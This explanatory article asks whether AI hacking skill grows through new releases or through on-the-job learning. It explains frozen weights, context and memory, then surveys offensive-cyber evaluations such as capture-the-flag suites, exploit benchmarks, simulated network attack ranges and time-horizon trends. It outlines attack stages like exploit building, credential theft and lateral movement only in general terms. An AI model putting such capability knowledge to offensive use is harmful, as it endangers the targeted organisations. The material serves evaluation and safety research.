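# Do AI hacking skills grow through new model releases rather than through learning on the job?

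## What does it mean that an AI model stops learning when it is released?

Large language models, such as those used in ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that learn from huge quantities of text to write prose and code. With a command line and a few other tools, they can also look for security flaws in software and attack computer systems. They do nearly all their learning before release. After that, a model may work for months without getting any better at its work, and improvement usually comes when the developer replaces it with a newly trained model.

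The phrase "stops learning" is imprecise, and how much it matters that a model stops learning at release depends largely on which part of the system stops. Some writers consider it a serious limit on what AI can do, and therefore on how dangerous AI can be.

### Training, checkpoints and release

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units with many connections between them. Each connection has a number for its strength, called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a long series of corrections in which an algorithm adjusts the connections when the model gets something wrong, so that it does better. Nobody writes a rule for reading a web server's error log, so if the finished model can read one, that ability is in its weights.

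Pre-training is the first large pass over data. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little practice at completing tasks.

Post-training comes after that. In one form, developers continue training the model on a narrower set of examples, such as a large body of radiological images. In another, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones change its weights. The reward can come from people's ratings or, where a task has a checkable answer, from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is right. Much of hacking can be checked this way, since an attempt to get into a system either works or doesn't. Developers usually alternate between post-training and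 testing until the model does what they want.

During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which they can test, throw away, train further or release. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, built its Composer 2 model on a checkpoint called Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. For Composer 2.5, it went back to the same checkpoint and did more training on harder tasks. So a new release need not start from nothing. Bengio and colleagues describe continual fine-tuning, in which each round of training starts from the previous version and abilities accumulate. This is cheaper than retraining a model on everything it already knew plus the new material, which Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 explainer on an AI news site, wrongly says developers must do.

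Despite its name, continual fine-tuning is a kind of batch retraining. The developer trains a new or updated model offline, then releases it to replace the old one. The release can be open to everyone or limited to selected users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, on November 9, 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5.2 to customers generally and Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities, only to organisations that had passed its verification programmes.

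### What stays fixed and what can still change

Anthropic is unusually explicit that its released models have frozen weights, meaning weights that do not change while the model is in use. In *Model IDs and versioning*, it promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model identifier, and it gives each newer version a new identifier. The promise does not cover the systems around the model, such as the safety filters and the software that routes requests, and changes to these occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. Customers can also rewrite their own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop. A security service may therefore improve between releases because someone wrote better tools for the same model.

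The other thing that changes is the context, which is the text in front of the model: its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened, the output of the commands it has run. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, put the relation in a short formula. They write a model's behaviour as

π_θ(· | c)

where θ stands for the weights and c for the context, and the whole expression gives the probability of each thing the model might do next. Experience can affect later behaviour by either route. Ordinary use changes c and leaves θ alone.

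A released model can still use new information within its context window, the text it can read while working. If a command fails, the model can read the error, try something else, and still avoid the same mistake forty steps later because the error message is still in the window. Anthropic's *Context windows* calls this space a "working memory" and separates it from the data the model learned from in training. Current flagship Claude models take up to a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. When the window is nearly full, the application has the model summarise the conversation and continues from the summary, which may omit details. A new conversation starts without any of this information.

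A released model can still use information from earlier conversations if it has notes to read. Anthropic has a memory tool that lets Claude write files to a directory and consult them in later conversations. Anthropic, Transformer and the software blogger Sean Goedecke all compare such notes to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos facts on his body. In *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, Goedecke does not count the notes as learning.

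A model whose weights are fixed can still improve by rereading its earlier attempts. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a small language model streams of related tasks, each set in a single environment such as a code repository or database, and compared ways of carrying experience from one task to the next. Letting the model reread its earlier attempts, without changing its weights, helped more than either of two methods of updating the weights did alone. The model spent less effort looking up things it had already found, but it often skipped inspecting the current task or checking its answer. Adding reinforcement learning to the rereading partly corrected this. Old and new experience must both fit in the model's limited context, and the model has to process all of it again. Storing experience in the weights takes up no room in the context, but updating them requires a lot of computation, and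 an update that helps with one task can hurt performance on another.

Continual learning is a model's lasting improvement from its own experience while in use. Definitions differ on whether the model itself has to change. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a 2026 survey of the field, notes that extra computation on a single query usually leaves the system unchanged afterward, but it also includes cases where the software around a model accumulates the information. By that definition, an agent that keeps good notes already learns continually. Goedecke says that the people who call continual learning the great missing piece mean changes to the weights. That narrower sense is more useful here because it describes something that commercial models with frozen weights clearly lack. Research systems do have it in some form, such as Titans, a Google design described by Transformer in which a small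 memory module updates its own weights while the larger model beside it stays frozen.

Developers freeze a model's weights at release partly because further training would probably make the model worse. Continuing to train it would be easy, on Goedecke's account, because a developer could simply feed users' input into its existing training process. But training needs constant supervision, and new material tends to overwrite old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A hostile user might also plant something in the weights that does damage much later. Changing the weights would also mean that earlier tests and reviews no longer described the model. By the time a model has been in use for a while, it has a benchmark report, a security review, integration tests and perhaps an external sign-off, and *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that each of these refers to a specific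 set of weights.

### A slope and a staircase

A penetration tester attacks a company's systems, with its permission, so that the company can fix the weaknesses she finds. A tester who starts a new job in January learns over the year which of the company's servers nobody maintains, which of her habits waste time, and how to do a few things she could not do when she arrived. No single day makes much difference, but by December she is clearly better at the job.

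The company also pays for an AI testing service, whose supplier replaces the underlying model in March, June, September and December. Through January and February the model is, in Goedecke's words, "always exactly as capable as the first moment you use them". When the new model arrives in March, the service can immediately do things it could not do the day before. By the end of the year the service, like her, is better than it was in January, but it has improved in four steps while she has improved gradually. That difference doesn't determine which of them ends the year more capable.

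Part of what the tester learns is specific to this one company. The new model improves through training done elsewhere, and its only information about the company's servers is in the notes from the previous model. But every customer of the service gets the improvement at about the same time, while the tester's experience stays mostly with her.

Lessons also take time to reach a released model's weights. Suppose a developer releases a model every T months and stops adding training material L months before each release. A new lesson then takes between L and L + T months to reach the weights of a released model, if the developer includes it at all. If T is three and L is two (numbers chosen only for illustration), the delay is between two and five months. The tester may learn the lesson by the end of the afternoon. The old model can use it by then too, if somebody puts a description in its context,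 but it will need the description again next time.

An AI model can be superseded several times in about a year. Claude Opus 4.5 has a November 2025 date in its identifier. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that when the company announced the model's retirement on November 23, 2026, it recommended Opus 5.5 as the replacement. Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 had come out in between. Customers don't have to switch at each release, but they do eventually, because requests to a retired model fail.

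The steps between releases can also be very small. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of its current Composer checkpoint, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and deploys it if it has not got worse. The cycle takes about five hours. This is still batch retraining, with T and L measured in hours, because a checkpoint does not change while it is serving users and each new one has to pass tests before it replaces the last. It resembles continual learning in that the lessons come from use. Goedecke guesses that OpenAI does something similar more slowly, training GPT-5 in the background and turning some of the checkpoints into later releases. If he is right, the difference between the two kinds of learning is partly a matter of how often the developer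 releases a new model.

### Finding flaws, building exploits, carrying out an attack

"Hacking skill" covers several abilities that don't necessarily improve together. NIST's *vulnerability* collects definitions from US government standards, which describe a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, or in its security procedures, controls or implementation, that somebody could exploit. A server that still accepts the manufacturer's default password has a vulnerability even if its software has no flaws. An exploit turns such a weakness into unauthorised access or control. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* defines it as a tool that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system.

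Finding flaws means examining software or a running system and noticing where it can go wrong. The result may be just an input that crashes a program. Defenders do the same work, because they cannot fix a flaw they do not know about.

Building an exploit usually starts with a known vulnerability. Most crashes don't come close to giving an attacker control of the machine, and modern software has defences meant to prevent attackers from gaining it. *ExploitBench* (2026) treats finding crashes and building the components of a working exploit as different capabilities, which require different skills in human experts too. A model could therefore be very good at finding bugs but poor at exploiting them.

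Carrying an attack through a network is a third skill. An intruder who has got into one computer has seldom reached his target. He still has to learn what else is on the network, gain further access one step at a time, keep that access, and finally steal or destroy something. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents in security, lists assembling multi-step attack paths separately from generating exploits, and notes that it involves reasoning about what each step requires and what privileges it gives. Some steps may need no new exploit, only a password that someone left in a file. But the attacker does need to keep a good record of a long job, and a frozen model relies heavily on its context for this. Most tests measure isolated skills rather than a whole attack, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a high score on one of the three skills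 is weak evidence about the other two.

### Open-weight and closed models

Where the weights are kept also matters. People can use a closed model only through its developer's app or programming interface, while the weights stay on computers the developer controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run them on their own machines and modify them. Many people call these models open source, but most come without the training data and training code, so outsiders can use and modify them but can't repeat the training.

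The developer of a closed model decides when to replace it and can withdraw the old version. The developer of an open-weight model can release a better one, but cannot recall copies already downloaded or make anyone switch. The weights of those copies stay fixed while the model runs, as with any other model, but someone with a copy and enough computing power can do more post-training and produce a new checkpoint, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. An open-weight model can therefore keep improving through batch retraining by other people after its original developer has stopped working on it.

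## Why do some people think a model that cannot learn on the job is less dangerous?

The sceptical case began with office work. In a June essay, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, explained why he expected AI to take longer to transform the economy than some of his guests did. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build small tools with language models to help produce the podcast. He wanted them to rewrite automatic transcripts for readability, pick out clips worth posting, and sometimes write an essay with him, passage by passage. These are short tasks with text as input and output, which should suit a language model perfectly, but he rated the models five out of ten.

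It bothered him more that they stayed at five. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things, such as what he and the audience liked, and changing how they worked. With a model he could only rewrite the instructions, and this brought far less improvement than he got from people. He concluded that people are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and get a little more efficient each time, and less because of their raw intelligence.

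Patel compares using a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. Normally a child learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing how it sounds and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

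Patel accepts that models improve within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its first suggestions were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result, it could make good suggestions for the next one. It lost that improvement when the session ended. Summaries of earlier work helped less than he had hoped. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary had left out the reason for it. He therefore disagreed with Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who had told him that AI would automate white-collar work within five years even if AI progress stalled completely. Patel thought that less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear in that case.

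### Training skills in one at a time

Six months later, Patel (2025) found support for his view in what AI developers were spending money on. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for reinforcement learning, where a model might rehearse using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People don't need a special training phase for every program they may one day have to use. He argues that if models will soon be able to learn such things on the job, this rehearsal is pointless, and if they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not close. By AGI he means something like AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

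Developers now pay doctors and people with PhDs to write out examples of their reasoning, then train models to imitate them. Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares this to expert systems, for which companies paid specialists to turn their thinking into code. Millidge took the need for so much expert effort as a sign that the models still lacked the core of learning that AGI would require, and slightly lengthened his forecasts.

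Patel uses a dinner conversation to show what he thinks such training misses. A biologist said that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that his field could easily train a model for it. Patel didn't dispute that, but he argued that another laboratory prepares its slides differently and would need its own training run, and that every job involves many such small judgments, which change from day to day. An employer hires a person to avoid building a training programme for each of them.

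One reply is that teaching a skill once, in training, costs less than having every copy of a model learn it again for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals (windows for typing commands to a computer), but he thinks people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. His concession matters more for hacking than for video editing, since hackers do much of their work at a terminal.

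### Who agrees, and who expects the gap to close

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in a November 2025 interview (*Ilya Sutskever*) that Patel was right to emphasize continual learning. People start a job lacking a huge amount of knowledge and make up for it by learning. Sutskever imagines a future superintelligence in the same way, as a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who knows little and is sent to become a programmer or a doctor.

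Sutskever's main complaint about current models is that they generalise much worse than people do. He describes one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, but Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. He suspects that developers make this worse by choosing practice tasks that look like the tests they want a new model to do well on. If he is right, test scores will overstate what models can do in practice, and this could apply to hacking as much as to programming.

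Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed make a more general version of the argument, which they call the big world hypothesis. They argue in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent can only approximate it and has to keep updating its approximations. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning in this way.

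Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects models to be able to learn on the job soon. Transformer reports that in August 2025 he said continual learning might be easier than it seemed, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel (2026) that there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

Amodei also thought that AI could do most things without learning on the job. Training gives a model a far wider range of knowledge than any one person has. The model then learns more from what it reads during a task. Amodei considered this a weaker and shorter-lived form of learning on the job, but pointed out that a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. In programming, he said, few customers complain that Claude hasn't spent a year at their company, because it can learn from the codebase what a new employee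 would take months to pick up. Patel objected that a codebase works as an external memory, and that he didn't know how many other jobs have one.

Amodei said in an aside that "maybe all of the national security implications" of AI could arrive without continual learning. He didn't mention hacking there.

### What Patel now expects

Patel did not expect the limit to last. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. Copies of a model could then pool what they had learned in thousands of different jobs, which no group of people can do, and the combined system might become superintelligent without further advances in algorithms. By December he expected the ability to arrive in stages, with human-level continual learning still five to ten years off. He also expected diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants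 would learn a great deal from their work but he doubted that the millionth would add much. On his view, any safety that comes from AI's inability to learn on the job would therefore be temporary, and AI could become much more powerful afterward.

His timelines have since become much shorter. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI that at least matches the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. But he hasn't concluded that models can now learn on the job. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor".

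He changed his mind because of the prospect of AI doing AI research, a field in which researchers can measure many results automatically. He now thinks this could produce as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. In December 2025 he found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build a human-like learner. He still believes that current models lack that ability, but he no longer takes this as a reason to expect slow progress, because better models can come from research and retraining.

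### From office work to hacking

Patel's argument is about useful work. He doesn't apply it to hacking, and neither do Sutskever, Sutton or Javed in the interviews described here. A reader might infer from their views that a less useful model is also less dangerous.

It is a natural inference, because a long intrusion has a lot in common with a new job. The intruder arrives in an unfamiliar organisation, finds out how things work there, makes mistakes and has to do better the next day. If a model can't grow into the job of editing Patel's podcast, perhaps it can't grow into the job of robbing a bank's network either. The argument might run as follows:

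1. Serious attacks need growing skill. An intruder has to know more at the end of an attack than at the beginning, and has to get better from one attack to the next as targets become harder.
2. Skill of this kind grows through practice, meaning attempts on real targets and the lessons of failure.
3. A released model does not learn from practice. Its weights are frozen, and it loses what it has worked out in a session unless someone saves it.
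4. The danger from a released model therefore stays bounded by the skill it had on the day of its release.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is weaker than it may sound. The bound on a model's skill can be high, and a model that could break into most hospitals on the day of its release would be dangerous even if it never improved. The conclusion also applies to only one release at a time. Reassurance about AI hacking in general would also require that later releases not raise the bound by much, and nothing in the four steps supports that.

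A weakness that makes a model a poor employee might do much less to limit the harm it can cause. Patel hires a human editor because he wants the whole job done well every week, and a model that does it fairly well isn't good enough. But a criminal who can try a thousand companies may be content with a model that fails at 990 of them.

Frozen weights also mean that earlier safety tests still describe the model. Transformer quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi warning at Davos in January 2026 that continual learning could undo this. But a predictable model can still be very good at hacking.

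### What "skill" might mean

"Skill" in the argument could mean at least three things, and different evidence would count against the argument under each meaning.

It could mean general hacking ability, the part that a hacker takes along from one target to the next, such as recognising a common programming error or knowing how to turn it into an exploit. Suppose testers give each new model the same hacking test with the same tools and the same limit on how long it can work. Write s_n(t) for the score of the nth release, t months after it came out. Because the weights are frozen, sceptics and their opponents should both expect that

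s_n(t) = s_n(0)

apart from chance variation. A flat line for a single release therefore supports neither side.

The disagreement is about the size of the step from one release to the next, s_{n+1}(0) − s_n(0). A sceptic who thinks general ability depends on practice against real targets should expect this step to be small. She could allow for larger gains on tasks much like those developers used in training, in line with Sutskever's account of the over-practised student. But she would struggle to explain large gains in release after release on real software as well as on puzzles.

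"Skill" could also mean knowledge of one target, such as which administrator reuses passwords or where the company keeps its backups. On this reading, each new release starts with no more knowledge of a given network than the one before, so a sceptic should expect successive releases to improve much less on long attacks, where most of the work is finding out how the network is set up, than on short self-contained tasks. She should also expect a single release to do well early in an attack, then stall or repeat itself as its context fills up and summaries drop details. A second attack by the same release on the same network a month later should go no better than the first.

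Researchers could test this by having a model attack the same simulated network twice, giving only some copies notes from the first attempt. If the notes made the second attempt much quicker, frozen weights would not do much to stop a model from acquiring this kind of skill. Patel's experience with summaries is a reason to doubt that notes would help that much. But he called software engineering "very text-based" and worried mainly about other kinds of work. Much of what a hacker needs to know about a target is also text, such as source code, settings, logs and lists of accounts. In that respect hacking seems closer to Amodei's example of the codebase than to video editing.

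"Skill" could also mean adjusting to defenders who respond. A company that notices an intruder changes its passwords, repairs the flaw and sets up an alarm for similar attempts. A human intruder then thinks of another approach. Every copy of a frozen model has the same weights, so copies given the same instructions behave in much the same way. A defence that stops one copy may therefore stop many others, and defenders can run the model on their own systems to learn what it tends to find. Sutton and Javed's hypothesis fits this reading best, because a fixed approximation becomes less accurate as the world changes.

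A sceptic should expect a single release to become less dangerous with age. Its success rate against real, defended targets should fall in the months after release, even while its score on an unchanging test stays the same. A new release would reverse some of that fall, then decline in turn. If an old model kept succeeding against defenders who knew it well, that would be evidence against the sceptic's view, unless the criminals using it had kept it effective by changing its tools and instructions, because then they would have done the learning.

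How much protection this gives depends on how quickly defenders respond compared with how often developers release new models. If developers release a new model every three months and defenders take six months to respond to each one, a model's effectiveness will hardly have begun to decline before its replacement arrives. Tests with fixed targets can't detect this decline because the defenses don't change.

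## How is hacking skill measured so that releases can be compared?

To compare two releases, testers give both the same tasks, the same scaffold and the same token budget, which is the amount of text a model may read and write during an attempt. They repeat each attempt several times to see how much of the difference in scores is due to chance. Choosing the tasks is harder. If they are too easy, every new model gets nearly full marks, and if they are too hard, every model gets zero. In both cases, testers can't tell how much the newer release improved.

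### Puzzles with a hidden answer

Capture-the-flag tasks come from competitions between human hackers. The organisers hide a short string, called a flag, in a system with a weakness, and a player submits the string to prove she has broken in. A computer can check the answer instantly. Cybench, for example, contains 40 professional-level tasks from four such competitions.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that has tested models since 2023, has its own suite of 96 short hacking tasks. They include attacking websites, breaking cryptography, and reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program works. AISI sorts the tasks by how much experience a person would need. For comparisons with older models it uses 70 of them, which AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* divides as follows:

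| Level | Who could typically solve the tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical job, such as a data analyst, but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with about 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than 10 years | 8 |

Scores for each level show what a single total would hide, such as whether a new release gained five points by solving a few more easy tasks or by solving its first expert ones, which would be much more significant. But with only eight expert tasks, solving one more raises the score at that level by 12.5 percentage points. The labels also depend on judgment. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, put apprentice-level work at less than a year's experience.

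Scores are comparable only at the same token budget. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the chart for the two easier levels uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt and goes back to 2022. The chart for the two harder levels uses a limit of 50 million and starts in August 2025. Scores also depend on the scaffold. Two weeks of work on it once raised a model's success rate on AISI's tasks by nearly ten percentage points.

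These puzzles test one skill at a time, with no active defender. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* adds that they leave out the help AI gives defenders. Many of the older ones are also close to saturated, meaning the best models score too near the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, has saturated Cybench, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). A test can saturate below 100% because some tasks contain mistakes that make them impossible to solve.

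### Building exploits for known flaws

*CyberGym* (2025) tests whether a model can reproduce past vulnerabilities, using 1,507 of them from 188 software projects. The model receives a project's code and a written description of one flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. The attempt succeeds if the input crashes the flawed version of the program but not the repaired one. People often group CyberGym with tests of exploitation, but it doesn't test whether the model can go on to exploit the flaw.

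Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated. About 5% of its descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and its instructions don't make it very clear that only the described flaw counts. Anthropic has reported that leading models can crash the programs more than 95% of the time when any flaw counts. Models may therefore lose many of the remaining points for reasons that have little to do with skill.

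*ExploitBench* goes further by testing models on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers. Experts know or strongly suspect that each flaw allows arbitrary code execution, meaning an attacker can make the target run any code. A model climbs a ladder of 16 capabilities, such as reading any part of the program's memory, and its score is the share it reaches. The model may modify its own copy of V8 while experimenting, but the grader uses an untouched copy.

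The benchmark groups the capabilities into tiers, with tier 1 at the top. Of nine models tested, four tended to stop before reaching tier 3 and four more before reaching tier 2, while Mythos Preview usually reached tier 1. Counting only complete exploits would probably have shown little difference among the other eight models.

But V8 is a single program, and skill at attacking it may not carry over to others. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) includes 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. The model gets the code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch that fixed it. It has two hours to use these to run unauthorised code, and must retrieve a flag that it could not otherwise reach as proof. A second AI system then reads the record and rejects the attempt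 if the model used an easier flaw or copied a published exploit.

Testers can also switch standard defences on or off. One such defence, address space layout randomisation, puts a program's code and data in unpredictable places in memory, so that an attacker doesn't know where to find them. Comparing results with and without these defences, which are common in real software, shows how much they reduce a model's success. The main scores come from runs with the defences off, so they overstate what a model could do to well-protected software.

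The scores are also hard to interpret as percentages, because some of the 898 flaws may not allow code execution. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that they think 60–70% do when the defences are off. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of all the flaws, but 27% of the exploitable ones if the true share is 65%.

How long a model keeps working also affects its score. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, fewer than the 15 solved by its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but it also spent less time on each task, an average of 14 minutes compared with 67. A release can score worse because it stops earlier, even if it is no less skilled.

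### Attacks on a simulated network

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. In AISI's "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a company's network and has to steal data from a protected database. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the attack takes 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 paper that reuses AISI's data, groups the steps into nine milestones that involve exploring the network, exploiting weaknesses, stealing credentials, moving from machine to machine and reverse engineering software. The model has a standard set of hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens. When its context fills up, the scaffold condenses the earlier part of the record.

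AISI reports how many steps a model completes on average and how many of its attempts reach the end. The average can be used to compare models that never finish. But some steps are much harder than others, so two models with similar averages may differ greatly in skill if a difficult step lies between those averages.

AISI points out that a model may get stuck because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step, or because it can't keep planning and acting over such a long job. A sceptic who thinks frozen weights limit long attacks would expect the second, but the step count alone doesn't show which it was. Testers could find out by starting a fresh copy of the model at the step where the first one stopped. AISI did something similar with an earlier range, scoring models on each of the first three of nine flags in isolation.

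Each attempt is independent, so a model can't use what it learned in one attempt in the next. The range therefore measures how well a release performs on an unfamiliar network, and can't show how much notes would help it on a second attempt at the same network.

AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview on it, the model failed to finish because it got stuck in the part of the range made of ordinary IT systems. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the model can attack industrial equipment.

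AISI estimates that "The Last Ones" would take a human expert 20 hours, but Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, gives AISI's estimate as 14. Neither explains the difference, though AISI may have revised its figure. Both numbers are estimates, not the recorded times of people who completed the attack. The gap is about half a doubling in task length. It doesn't affect AISI's published trend in task length, which leaves out the ranges because AISI considers two too few to include.

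A more serious weakness is that the ranges have no security staff or defensive software, and there is no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that a successful model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access. AISI can't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, and it plans to build ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

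*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports tests of an attacking agent on simulated networks, both without opposition and against a defending agent built on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. Adding a defender comes closer to testing whether a model can adjust when defenders respond. But a new release may improve both agents, so researchers would need to keep the defender the same across releases to measure the attacker's progress.

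CyScenarioBench, made by the AI security company Irregular, also tests long attacks. Its score is the share of attempts in which the model completes the entire scenario. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explains that success requires keeping track of the attack across several systems and repeated setbacks. Irregular has two other suites, one for short technical tasks and one for open-ended research on real targets, so it can check whether a model that does well on isolated skills can also combine them.

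Scoring only complete attacks avoids giving a model credit for an easy opening, but it hides early progress. At the end of 2025, every model with a published result scored zero on CyScenarioBench. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, later scored zero too, even though it often finished exploring the target or completed the first stage of exploitation. The first score above zero on such a test may look like a sudden leap even if the underlying skill has been growing for some time.

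### From success rates to hours

Comparing a score of 40% on one test with 60% on another requires knowing how hard each test is. The time horizon is an attempt to put such scores on a common scale by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed it for software tasks, and others have since applied it to hacking.

The first step is to time people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, recruited skilled professionals and took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, a kind of average that one very slow person affects less. A model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers recorded each attempt as a success or a failure. Models generally fail more often on tasks that take people longer. To describe this decline, the researchers fitted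 a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β determines how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is exactly one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. For an 80% chance, β(ln h − ln t) has to equal ln(0.8/0.2), or ln 4, which gives

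t₈₀ = h × 4^(−1/β)

AISI uses the 80% horizon for hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a horizon of 16 minutes. This means AISI expects the model, given 2.5 million tokens per task, to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite. The model itself may take more or less than 16 minutes.

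Predicting the model's results on longer tasks also requires β, which we can estimate roughly from METR's software results, though hacking tasks may differ. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the factor is five, Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon is 80 minutes and β is about 0.86. The formula then gives it a 56% chance of success on a one-hour task and 28% on a four-hour task. A model with a 16-minute 80% horizon may therefore complete some tasks that take an expert half a day, which matters if an attacker can keep trying.

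The last step is to find the trend across releases. Researchers plot each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit an exponential curve:

H(d) = H₀ × 2^(d/D)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, d is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time. If the horizon rises from 16 minutes to 64 in ten months, it has doubled twice and D is five months. The horizons are estimated without using release dates, so the method does not force the growth to be exponential. AISI fits its curve only to the models that were the best available when they came out. That leaves few data points, but removing any one model from its February 2026 estimate changed the doubling time by less than a month.

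Human times are the weakest part of the calculation. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Even measured times depend on who does the work. In a small experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better, so the horizon is best read as a comparison with a skilled newcomer. An expert who already knew a company's network would probably finish the same attack much sooner.

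Some of these errors matter less for comparing releases than for judging a single one. If a suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon will be too long, but the trend may still be about right. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues trust their trend more than any individual horizon.

The problem is worse for the longest tasks. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which takes 12 hours, and few human timings for any of them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Testers need tasks that a model sometimes fails to find the point where its success rate falls to 80%, and without enough of them the upper limit of the estimate becomes very uncertain. Without the 2.5-million-token cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The cap makes the releases comparable, but the resulting horizons understate what the newest models can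 do.

Equal multiples of the time horizon may not represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on METR's 228 software tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. AISI's 16-minute example falls within that 2-to-30-minute range. If hacking tasks follow the same pattern, a trend that starts in this range would exaggerate the early growth in skill.

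### How the Lyptus study differs

Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, independently estimated hacking time horizons. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus used 291 tasks and worked with ten professional security experts. The study grew out of an earlier one by Lyptus's founder, Sean Peters. In *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters writes that one limitation of that first study was that each model got only one try at a task.

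Lyptus covers a longer period than most hacking tests, from GPT-2 in 2019 to models released in early 2026. It needed very easy tasks to measure such old models. One of the test sets it used, NL2Bash, only requires a model to turn a plain-English instruction into a computer command. The oldest part of the trend therefore reflects basic computer skills more than hacking.

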